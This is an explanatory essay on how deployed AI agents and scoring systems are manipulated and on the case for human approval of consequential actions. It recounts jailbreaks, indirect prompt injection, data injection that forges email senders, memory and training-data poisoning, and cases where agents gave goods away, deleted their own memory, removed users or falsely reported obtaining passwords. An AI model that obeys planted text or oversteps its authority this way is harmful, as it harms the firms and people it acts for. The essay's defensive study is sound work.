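# Manipulation of AI systems and the case for human control over automated decisions

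## AI systems that act, and the ways people can control them

Manipulating an AI system means giving it input deliberately chosen to make it act against the intentions of its owner or user. The subject has become more important because companies now let many AI systems send email, change records, refund customers and pay bills, as well as answer questions. Other systems, often much older and simpler, score loan applications or rank job applicants. An automated decision is one that affects people or property and is made by a system without a person deciding the case. Much of the debate about guarding against manipulation is about whether a person must approve each of these decisions, watch them as they happen, or handle the complaints.

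### From text to action

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers inside the model, which the developer adjusts during training on a huge body of text. Further training teaches the model to hold a conversation. The *Model Spec* (2025), in which ChatGPT's developer OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, describes this as training on lists of messages in which the model plays only one participant, the assistant. Language models are the best-known example of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

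So far, the model has only produced text. It connects to the outside world through tools, which are programs it can call to do specific jobs, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment.

A firm that buys from several hundred suppliers might set up an AI accounts assistant. The assistant reads suppliers' emails and invoices, checks them against the firm's purchase orders and supplier records, and can issue payments through the firm's bank. A clerk in the accounts department gives it tasks in ordinary English. For example, the clerk might ask it to pay whatever falls due this week while a timber merchant's invoice for £4,200 is in the mailbox.

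OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides what happens next into five steps. The firm's application sends the model the clerk's request, with a list of the available tools and the details each one needs. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in those details, such as the payee, amount and reference for a payment. The application reads the call and runs the matching code, which contacts the bank. It then sends the model the result, along with everything that went before. Finally, the model writes either a closing message for the clerk or another tool call, which starts the cycle again. The timber merchant's invoice would take at least three rounds, because the assistant has to fetch the email and look up the purchase order before it can pay.

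When an AI model calls a tool, it in effect writes a request that ordinary software carries out. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a training page for developers, explains that the model returns a structured call and the developer's code, not the model, runs the function. Most controls over an agent's actions apply after the model makes the request and before the software carries it out. The application can wait for a clerk to approve the call, refuse any payment above a fixed sum, or send the call to a second model for checking.

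It is much easier to guarantee that a tool call has the right format than that its values are correct. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the developer's specification, so that an amount arrives as a number and no required field is missing, but the number may still be wrong. OpenAI's guide also advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the application already holds, and gives the example of a refund tool that takes the order number from code. For the accounts assistant, this would mean taking the bank account number from the firm's supplier record. If the payment tool instead accepts any account number the model supplies, text in an email can determine where the money goes.

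An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, as the accounts assistant does. Definitions vary, and the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He made an exception for the Anthropic article of the same title, which he was recommending. In that article, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates agents from workflows. A workflow follows a path that a programmer fixed in advance, such as reading an invoice, matching it and paying it, and a model might do only the reading. In an agent, the model's own output determines the next step, so the accounts assistant might query an odd invoice with the supplier, search for an older order, or go straight to payment. Anthropic describes the typical agent as a language model using tools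 in a loop, and warns that this freedom brings higher costs and the potential for compounding errors. For example, if the assistant picks the wrong supplier record in its first step, the remaining steps will apply to the wrong supplier even if it carries them out correctly.

### Systems that score people

Plenty of automated decisions involve no language model and no tools. A lender's scoring software takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates the probability *p* that the applicant will default. The lender then applies a rule. If a repaid loan earns *G* and a default loses *L*, lending pays on average when

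(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, that is, when *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With a gain of £600 and a loss of £6,000, the cut-off is about 9.1%. The software accepts an applicant at 9.0% and refuses one at 9.2%. People at the lender chose the data, the estimates of gain and loss, and the rule, but nobody considered either applicant.

Hiring software similarly scores each application, then either applies a cut-off or ranks the applications. If the software rejects everyone below the cut-off, those rejections are automated decisions. If a recruiter reads the ranked applications and chooses among them, a person has made the decision, at least formally, though a recruiter who always takes the top five has nearly handed it to the software.

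A manipulator can do much less with these systems than with an agent. An applicant who overstates his income can shift his score and perhaps get a loan he should not have. He cannot make the scoring software send an email or pay a stranger, because it only produces a score and has no tools.

### Who can influence the system

The accounts assistant reads text from people with very different levels of authority over it. The firm is the owner. It writes the standing instructions (usually through a developer), connects the records and chooses the tools. The clerk is the user. Everyone else is an outsider, including suppliers and anyone else who can send a message to the firm's mailbox. Outsiders have no right to direct the assistant, but it has to read what they write to do its job.

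OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that instructions from different sources can conflict, and the company ranks them in what it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some. By default, then, an assistant should not follow instructions in an email it fetches through its mailbox tool.

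The application labels each message with its source, and the model cannot alter that label. But a model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so whether it follows the ranking of sources depends on how well it was trained to. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

The firm's assistant could follow the ranking perfectly and still be manipulated. An invoice has no authority over the assistant, but the assistant has to rely on it for the amount, the due date and the goods. A notice that a supplier has changed banks may be true and useful, or the sender may have made it up to divert a payment. The false notice is manipulation even though it contains nothing that looks like a command to the assistant.

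### Manipulation, mistakes and overreach

Suppose the firm finds that the assistant has paid £42,000 when only £4,200 was due. The assistant may have misread the invoice, which would be a mistake that no one intended. Or an outsider may have manipulated the assistant with an email worded to cause this payment.

Overreach is a separate problem, in which an assistant does more than the user wanted even though nobody deceived it and it misread nothing. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to clear all overdue invoices, and one of them is blocked because the firm disputes it. The assistant has a tool that can lift blocks, so it lifts this one and pays. OpenAI gives a similar example of a misunderstood task, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. Requests rarely spell out every limit, and overreach happens when the assistant fills in too much of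 what was left unsaid. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

The *Model Spec* groups these failures a little differently. It puts models misled by a third party with models that misunderstood their task, and treats errors of execution separately. That grouping makes sense for designing a model's behaviour, since the system pursues the wrong goal in both cases, but the presence of an adversary matters more when deciding how to control the system. A firm can estimate fairly well how often its assistant misreads invoices by checking a few thousand past ones. The same check reveals little about manipulation, because a manipulator chooses the invoice, the timing and the wording, and can try again after a failure.

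Automated systems can cause harm on a large scale even when nobody manipulates them. In a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's social security agency, Centrelink, automated the detection and collection of debts and wrongly pursued many people for money, which defences against outsiders would not have prevented.

### Four arrangements

The firm can let the assistant decide alone. The application then runs every payment call immediately, and staff discover a bad payment only if they read the bank statement closely. This is the fastest arrangement, but it relies entirely on the model and any limits the firm has built into the tools to prevent bad payments.

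Putting a human in the loop means that an action waits until a person approves it. For example, an application holds a payment call while a clerk checks the payee, amount and account number against the invoice, and the clerk then releases or rejects it. Anthropic describes a looser version, in which agents pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they run into an obstacle, and otherwise carry on.

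With a human on the loop, the assistant makes payments while a person watches and can intervene. Writers on autonomous weapons use the same terms for a person who starts an attack (in the loop) and one who can abort it (on the loop). The clerk can cancel a suspicious payment if the firm queues payments for an hour before they reach the bank, but if the bank transfers the money immediately, she can only stop later payments.

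The last option is for a person to hear appeals after the decision has taken effect. This works only if somebody knows about the harm and has a reason to complain. A refused loan applicant usually does, and the lender can still grant the loan. But if the assistant has paid a fraudster, the fraudster has no reason to appeal, and the firm may not learn of the mistake until the real timber merchant calls about an overdue bill.

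Firms can combine these controls, for example by letting small payments through and holding large ones for approval. The combinations differ in controllability, or how far people can foresee, stop, reverse and redirect what a system does. An appeal can at best reverse an action that an approval step could have stopped beforehand, and OpenAI notes that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to undo.

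Engineers had a finer scale of human control long before language models were connected to systems such as banks. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses ten levels of automation, based on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a narrowed set, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts first and then informs the person automatically (7), only on request (8), or only if its program determines that it should (9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Human in the loop is level 5, and human on the loop covers roughly levels 6 and 7. The scale does not cover appeals, because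 it describes an operator and a machine and leaves out the person affected by the decision.

The 2000 paper also applied the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The accounts assistant can be near the top of the scale for gathering and analysis and at level 5 for the decision. This combination is common, but its drawback is that the clerk's approval is based on material the assistant has already selected and interpreted.

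Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A clerk who once matched invoices to orders now checks the machine's matches, which makes her prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Critics of the scale object to its implication that every gain in automation reduces human control. An assistant that does all the matching and shows the clerk the order, the invoice and any changed bank details side by side may well give her more control than she had when matching paper documents by hand.

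People who accept this still disagree about the remedy. Supporters of firm human control say that a person with authority, information and time must approve a consequential decision before it takes effect. Others rely on fixed limits, such as payment caps, lists of approved payees and least privilege (giving a system only the access its task needs), because these limits hold whatever the model has read. A third group favours an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver, because it can check far more actions than a person could.

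## How users and attackers manipulate deployed AI systems

Which of these remedies helps depends on the method of manipulation. A manipulator may talk to the system, plant something in a document it reads, corrupt its memory or training data, or adjust the features that a scoring program measures. A defence that stops one of these methods can fail to stop the others.

The published cases also differ in how much they prove. Most are demonstrations, in which researchers or testers attack a system to see whether the attack works. Others are attempts against real targets, with no known victim. Cases of proven loss of money or data are much less common, and they do not include some of the best-known stories about manipulated AI.

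### Persuading or deceiving the system

Developers train language models to help users and to refuse certain requests. Training makes both behaviors likely but doesn't guarantee them, and no separate program checks requests against the rules unless the developer or owner has added one. A jailbreak is a user's message that gets a model to break its rules. It works by using wording or a story that makes a helpful reply more probable than a refusal.

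An owner's business rules are probably easier to break than the developer's safety rules. The developer will have trained the model on many examples of dangerous requests and correct refusals. An owner's rule that nobody gets more than 5% off may exist only as a line in the standing instructions, where the model weighs it against everything else in the conversation, including a user's long, friendly argument for 10%.

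The standard example is the ChatGPT-based chatbot that Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership, had on its website in December 2023, using software from the firm Fullpath. One visitor got it to write a computer program and posted the screenshots, and others joined in. Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. According to The Decoder, the chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a luxury resort weekend. Chris Bakke asked the chatbot to agree to what customers proposed, supplied the words it should use, and then offered one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe. The chatbot accepted and, as Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* recounts, called this a legally binding offer.

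Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the dealership did not honor the offer and soon dropped the chatbot. The pranksters successfully manipulated a live system, but nobody has shown that this caused any loss beyond embarrassment. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said in remarks quoted by Gizmodo that the pranksters had kept trying for hours, that the chatbot had resisted many attempts, and that it had never disclosed confidential dealership data. His company learned of the pranks from an automated alert about unusual traffic, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). The dealership could disown the chatbot's promise because it was only text. An agent with a tool for issuing sales contracts could have left the dealership in a much worse position.

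The accounts assistant is less exposed to persuasion when only the clerk can give it tasks. If the firm also lets suppliers message it about their invoices, every supplier becomes a user. A supplier can then plead for early payment or claim to be the firm's finance director. Unless the application identifies the logged-in user to the assistant, it can judge who is writing only from the conversation.

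Anthropic has tested this kind of haggling with a real shop. For about a month in 2025, it let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, stock a fridge in its San Francisco office, set the prices and deal with customers over Slack, a chat service. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that staff talked Claudius into numerous discount codes and that it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Staff also tried to order sensitive items and to get instructions for making harmful substances, but Claudius refused.

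Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a sequel published that December, describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributed this to the two agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. A fixed procedure requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times with its research tools before quoting a price helped more.

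False claims still worked on Claudius. During a vote on a name for the AI manager, one employee said that an entire part of the organisation had voted for one name. Claudius accepted this without evidence, and after more confusion it announced that a staff member called Mihir was the shop's actual chief executive. The people overseeing the experiment had to take back control.

Anthropic then invited outsiders to try. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal installed the shop in its newsroom and opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, until it declared a free-for-all. Another made up a company rule and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and must stop charging, so Claudius cut all prices to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and it ended more than $1,000 in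 the red. The newer version, with Cash in charge, resisted for a while, until a reporter sent it a forged company document and forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority. Both agents accepted the forgeries.

The shop lost real money, but its owners had asked for the attack, so this was a demonstration with a small loss. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, said the model had fewer guardrails than the models the company gives its customers. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs thought the long record of conversations might have made it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals. But the forged minutes succeeded because Claudius had nothing to compare them with, not because of its guardrails or the long record. A human shop manager could have phoned a board member to verify them.

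Impersonation is a more direct version of the same trick. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents their own email accounts, chat access and virtual computers, and recruited twenty researchers to probe them for two weeks. One tester changed a Discord account's display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the tester had already made suspicious requests, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused. In a new private channel, with none of that history in its input, the same agent accepted the tester as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions and let the tester reassign administrative access.

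Another tester in the same study used guilt to manipulate an agent that had done something wrong, dismissing every remedy it offered as too little. The agent first removed names from its memory file and eventually agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete the file altogether. It reversed its decision to leave after one message from its owner. Shapira and colleagues attribute the agent's concessions to its training to respond helpfully to people who express distress. Both episodes took place in a laboratory, with agents the researchers had set up for the purpose.

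In the most serious known case of deception by users, attackers lied to a model to get around its developer's safety rules. Anthropic detected the spying operation in September 2025 and attributed it to a group that it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators connected Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to their own attack software. They told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing, which was plausible because such firms do break into their clients' systems with permission. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, so that each request looked legitimate by itself.

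Anthropic counted about 30 targets and confirmed a handful of intrusions, including one in which Claude extracted data from a technology company. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps. This is therefore a case of proven harm, although the account relies on the company's own investigation and doesn't identify the victims. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results, and their sustained activity eventually exposed them. The deception still worked for long enough to launch the campaign. It would be hard to prevent by making a model read more carefully, because the operators kept the evidence of their purpose out of what it read.

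### Planting instructions in what the agent reads

An attacker who cannot talk to an AI system directly can try to control it by planting instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages and emails among the places where attackers can put these instructions, along with PDFs, database records, images, audio, messages from another agent that an attacker has already compromised, and the descriptions of tools that an agent downloads.

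Older software had a similar problem. If a website inserted a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then handles the text only as something to store or look up, even if it contains a command.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces indirect prompt injection to the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data in the input to an agent's language model. If the application labels an email, the label is just more text in that input. Training can make the model give the label a lot of weight, but it cannot guarantee that the model will do so for every email, and attackers search for emails on which the training fails.

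The developer also cannot train the model to ignore everything in tool output, because the clerk wants the assistant to act on emails. An invoice that says "payable within 30 days to the account below" is worded much like an instruction, and the firm expects the assistant to comply with it. The assistant has to judge the purpose of such text to tell a planted instruction from a legitimate request.

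Suppose a stranger emails the firm an invoice that includes an instruction, hidden in white letters on a white background, to forward the supplier list to an outside address. When the clerk asks the assistant to pay whatever is due this week, the assistant calls its mailbox tool, and the application adds the email's text, including the hidden instruction, to the model's input. The model computes its next output from all of its input, and if the instruction has enough influence, the model calls the email tool with the supplier list attached. The application runs the call because it is correctly formatted and the model is allowed to send email. The assistant may then pay the invoices as the clerk asked, so nothing looks wrong.

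EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in a product that companies were already using. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could write an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents, leak internal files. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw, and no one reported any real-world abuse. It was still worrying because an attacker needed little more than the ability to email the victim.

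Attackers have since hidden instructions for AI agents on public websites. In summer 2026 the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described one that posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. Its makers had packed the page with search terms so that a programmer's agent would find it while looking for a way to fix an error. Text positioned off the visible screen claimed that the error came from a missing licence and that a $3 payment would resolve it. The page repeated the claim in structured data of the kind that search engines use to interpret a page, which some agents may give more weight than ordinary text. It also let agents pay about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and displayed a fake licence key after the payment.

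Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the attacker kept the sum small to avoid setting off fraud alerts and to stay within the spending limits that owners typically give their agents. If he is right, the attacker planned around a common fixed limit and hoped to make money by getting many agents to pay. Zscaler linked the same attacker to ten code repositories that pointed to similar sites.

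Zscaler then built an agent with browsing and payment tools, gave it no spending limit, and ran it against the page with 26 different models. Four made the payment: two of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Flash) and two of Meta's older Llama models. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the result, because the test ran in a sealed environment with no real funds. The websites themselves were a real attempt at an attack. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier schemes. The page also showed its demand to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent had paid.

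A second site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, at a slightly different web address. Its hidden text instructed models to rank it as the authoritative source, and its structured data falsely listed the real company's address as the publisher. When Zscaler gave the 26 models the genuine site for comparison, none mistook the fake for it. Without the genuine address, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other search results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw nothing else. This suggests that having a trustworthy record to check against may matter as much as being able to spot a planted command. For the accounts assistant, that record is the firm's own list of suppliers and their bank accounts.

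### False facts without any instruction

An attacker can also leave the assistant's task unchanged but give it false information to act on. The simplest way is to lie in the body of an email, as in the bogus notice of a change of bank details. A careful firm will tell its assistant to accept such notices only from the supplier's address on file. The assistant will then reject a notice sent from a stranger's account, provided it can tell who sent it.

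Choi and colleagues attack exactly that proviso. They call their method agent data injection, and they define it by comparison with planted instructions. Write *I* for the instructions from the owner and user. The agent's data has two parts: *T*, which its tools vouch for, such as the sender's address, and *U*, which outsiders can write, such as the body of an email. The attacker's text *A* always arrives as part of *U*. A planted instruction succeeds when

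Model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ Model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*),

which means that the model behaves almost as if the firm or the clerk had written *A*. Agent data injection succeeds when

Model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ Model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*),

so that the model behaves as if the mail software had vouched for *A*. The instructions are unchanged in the second case, and the agent goes on doing what the user asked.

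The attack exploits how applications package data for a model. A mailbox tool returns each email as a set of labelled fields, with punctuation separating the fields and emails. Ordinary software reads that punctuation by exact rules, but a language model infers the structure from how the text looks. An attacker can therefore write the body of one email to include text that resembles a second email with its own sender. Choi and colleagues found that the imitation did not need to be accurate, because models often treated characters as boundaries that a strict program would have read as ordinary text.

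In the accounts assistant's case, the firm would receive one email from a stranger, but the model would interpret it as two, the second apparently sent from the timber merchant's usual address and announcing a new bank account. The model would correctly apply the firm's rule about senders, but to an email the merchant never sent. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss the message because it contains none.

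The researchers built working attacks on commercial products. One targeted browser agents, which give each button on a page an identifier and use that identifier to click it. A planted product review imitated the entry for a "read more" button but used the identifier of the real "buy now" button. An agent summarising the reviews would try to click "read more" and place an order instead. The attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which numbered page elements in a predictable order, so the attacker could guess the right identifier. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers.

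Another attack targeted the programming agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A programmer might reasonably tell such an agent to apply only fixes from a project's maintainer, the person responsible for the code. The researchers posted a comment containing text that looked like a separate comment from a maintainer, and the agents followed the command in it. They also submitted a code change whose description imitated the record of a completed code check. The agents concluded that they had already inspected the change and merged code they had never read. The equivalent for the accounts assistant would be an invoice containing text that looks like the result of the assistant's own search for the purchase order, showing a perfect match.

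All of these are demonstrations, and The Hacker News knew of no public report of anyone using the method in a real attack. The attacker has to know how the target formats its data, which is easy to find out for open-source tools and harder for a cloud service. Choi told The Hacker News that his team had extracted the format from models from all three large vendors. He said the vendors had confirmed the attack but had not told him of any fix.

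In the team's simulated office tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no extra defences fell for 0.2% of planted instructions and 49.1% of false-data attacks. Developers had evidently made progress against planted instructions, which they were training against, but that progress did not carry over to false-data attacks, even though the attacker has the same access in both cases and can achieve much the same things.

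### Influence that lasts

The attacks described so far work while the manipulative text is in the model's input. Data poisoning means planting material in a system's training data or stored memory to change its later behaviour. Attackers have the opportunity to do this because every developer trains models on text that other people wrote, and many agents keep notes between sessions. The attacker does not have to be present when the harm occurs, or even know when it will.

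The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's instructions and memory in text files and adds them to the model's input at every turn. The agent can edit these files itself, which is how it learns its owner's preferences. A tester who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server Ash managed. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the document was on a website where the tester could keep editing it.

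Shapira and colleagues report that some of the tester's later amendments took the form of holidays, each with its own customs. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it sent one of them a manipulative email. Another holiday allowed it to send professional emails without asking permission. The tester also added a table of banned members, and when asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. Ash shared the link with other agents without anyone telling it to. The control was not fully automatic, because the tester had to remind Ash to check what day it was. Like the study's other episodes, this was a laboratory demonstration.

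Ash agreed to one document and later obeyed a different one at the same address. The accounts assistant could make the same mistake during routine work. A supplier writes that its current payment details are always on its website, which is true at the time, and the assistant makes a note of this. A year later, a criminal takes over the website and changes the account number, and the assistant looks it up there as its note suggests. If the firm searches that week's emails for the cause, it will find nothing suspicious.

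Poisoned training data is harder to inspect for, because its effect is stored in the numbers inside the model rather than in a readable file. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. People long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer because they train on more of it. If that share were one in a thousand, an attacker would need a thousand documents in a dataset of a million, but a million documents in a dataset of a billion.

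In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that contradicted this. They trained models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, although the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The planted documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

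A likely reason is that ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so adding more ordinary text does little to undo what the model learned from the planted documents. The experiment produced a fairly harmless behavior in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It leaves open whether a model could learn something more complicated from a few hundred documents, such as approving invoices from a certain company. An attacker would also have to get the documents past whatever filtering the developer does.

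The firm itself may be an easier target. If it trains a small model on its past invoices to recognise which ones are safe to pay, it is using training data that its suppliers wrote. A supplier could send many small, genuine invoices with an unusual reference code, all of which the firm pays without trouble. This trains the model to associate the code with safe invoices, and the supplier can wait a long time before using the code on a false one.

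### Inputs shaped to fool a score

A scoring program only produces a number, so manipulators look for inputs whose scores fall on the side of the threshold that benefits them.

Image classifiers are surprisingly easy to mislead in this way, and a simplified classifier shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image as genuine if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can change every input value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes then push the total in the same direction. If the weights have an average size of *m*, the total moves by

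ε × *m* × *n*.

A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. If the average weight is 0.001 and each value changes by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the total moves by 1.5, which could easily turn a confident "forged" into "genuine". Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.004 if the weights were all about the same size. A person would probably see no difference between the original and the altered image.

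Real image classifiers are more complicated, but over very small changes many behave enough like this one for the method to work. Computer-vision researchers have demonstrated the effect since 2013. An attacker who cannot see the weights can sometimes estimate the right direction by submitting many slightly different images and comparing their scores. A firm that screens scanned invoices for signs of forgery would be vulnerable to this if it told senders each scan's score.

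A loan-scoring program has perhaps twenty inputs, so an applicant cannot spread an invisible change across thousands of them, but he may not need to hide anything if nobody reads the form. If he has just missed the cut-off, he needs only a slightly better figure in a field the lender does not verify. If the lender gives instant quotes online, he can try several figures and keep the one that works.

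Applicants can manipulate hiring software more freely, especially when a language model reads the CV. An applicant can add text that the model will read but the recruiter will not see, just as an attacker hides instructions in a web page. The hidden text can be invented experience or a command to rate him highly. Choi and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, who hid invented experience in CVs to bias screening by language models. This takes less technical trickery than forging the sender of an email, since a CV already consists of the applicant's own claims. Hiding the text protects him from the recruiter, who might have asked about a job he never had. A scholar can do the same with a paper if the referee asks a language model for an opinion on it.

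Advertisers have tried something similar on live systems. Advertising platforms increasingly use AI to review large numbers of advertisements for scams, which gives scammers a reason to write for the reviewing model as well as for the customer. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has collected examples of hidden instructions on live websites. MalwareTips' *Fooling AI Agents*, which reproduces the team's findings, includes the first attempt the team had observed to get past an AI-based advertisement review. It also describes text set at a font size of zero, which people cannot see but programs can still read. The findings do not establish that any customer lost money as a result of the attempt. Unit 42 evidently took the risk seriously, since its article opens with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

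## The case for requiring a person's authorisation

A person who looked at the action before it took effect could have stopped many of these attacks. If a clerk has to approve every email with an attachment, and the assistant proposes to send the supplier list to a stranger, she will probably ask why, even if she never finds the white text in the invoice. Firm human control requires this kind of check for every consequential decision. Its supporters have several separate reasons, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

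### Nobody can list the inputs that will mislead a system

Ordinary software accepts only inputs that meet exact rules, so a programmer can work out in advance what a payment form will do with any entry. An AI agent takes in free text, and nobody can list every text that would make it do the wrong thing. Some of its actions, such as an instant bank transfer, are permanent. Supporters of firm control conclude that a person should authorise any action that people cannot undo, because outsiders can mislead the system in unforeseen ways.

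David C of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supplied the technical premise in December 2025. His *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no boundary between instructions and data. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user gets to do something the user could not do alone. Programmers know how to prevent this in ordinary software, but he thought that planted instructions "may never be totally mitigated", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The Record reports his conclusion that organisations have to manage the remaining risk through design and operation, which might mean limiting what they use the systems for.

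These premises show that something other than the model should have final control over irreversible actions, but not that it must be a person. A payment cap written into the application would qualify. The reason to prefer a person is that whoever sets a cap must do so in advance, without knowing what the next attack will look like. A £10,000 cap stops the assistant from paying £42,000 instead of £4,200, but it doesn't stop a £4,200 payment for timber that never arrived, which a clerk who knows the yard is empty might notice.

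### Copies share their weaknesses

Engineers often run several copies of a system so that one can take over when another fails. *Schneider on Security* explains that this assumes the failure of one copy is unlikely to affect the rest. That is reasonable for accidents on separate machines, but an attacker who compromises one copy can probably compromise the others by repeating the attack.

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same accounts assistant, and an attacker sends them all the same false invoice. If a clerk at each firm approves payments, and each clerk has an independent 1% chance of being fooled, about ten firms will lose money, and very rarely more than 25. If the assistant approves payments without a clerk, and 1% of possible false invoices fool it, an invoice chosen at random still fools ten firms on average, but it fools either none of them or all 1,000. The attacker can also buy access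 to the same assistant, test invoices in private until one works, and send only that one. He cannot test invoices on the clerks without risking that one of them raises the alarm.

Real copies differ more than this, because firms write different standing instructions and the software picks tokens partly at random. Only four of the 26 models that Zscaler tested paid the false licence fee. Clerks' mistakes are also not fully independent, since a plausible scam deceives people at many firms. The argument applies most strongly to a widely used product that most customers leave on its default settings.

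Requiring a clerk's approval may add protection even if she is easier to deceive than the assistant, provided that different things deceive her. Security engineers call this principle separation of privilege. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's classic statement of it, which says that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. Businesses have long used an equivalent called separation of duty, which *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines as trusting two different people only when they act together.

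The chance that a false invoice gets through both the assistant and the clerk is

P(assistant fooled) × P(clerk approves, given that the assistant was fooled).

Suppose an AI assistant accepts 5% of fraudulent invoices, and a clerk approves 10% of the resulting payments. Then 0.5% of the fraudulent invoices are paid. If the clerk sees only the assistant's own summary and approves 90% of the payments, 4.5% of the fraudulent invoices are paid, barely fewer than the 5% that would be paid without a clerk.

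The benefit of requiring authorisation therefore depends on the attack. A clerk won't follow hidden text in an invoice because she never sees it, and an email body that imitates a second email looks to her like one strange email. These attacks exploit how a model processes text, so the attacker would need another way to deceive her. But a bogus notice of new bank details can deceive the clerk as well as the model, unless she phones the supplier on the number in the firm's records.

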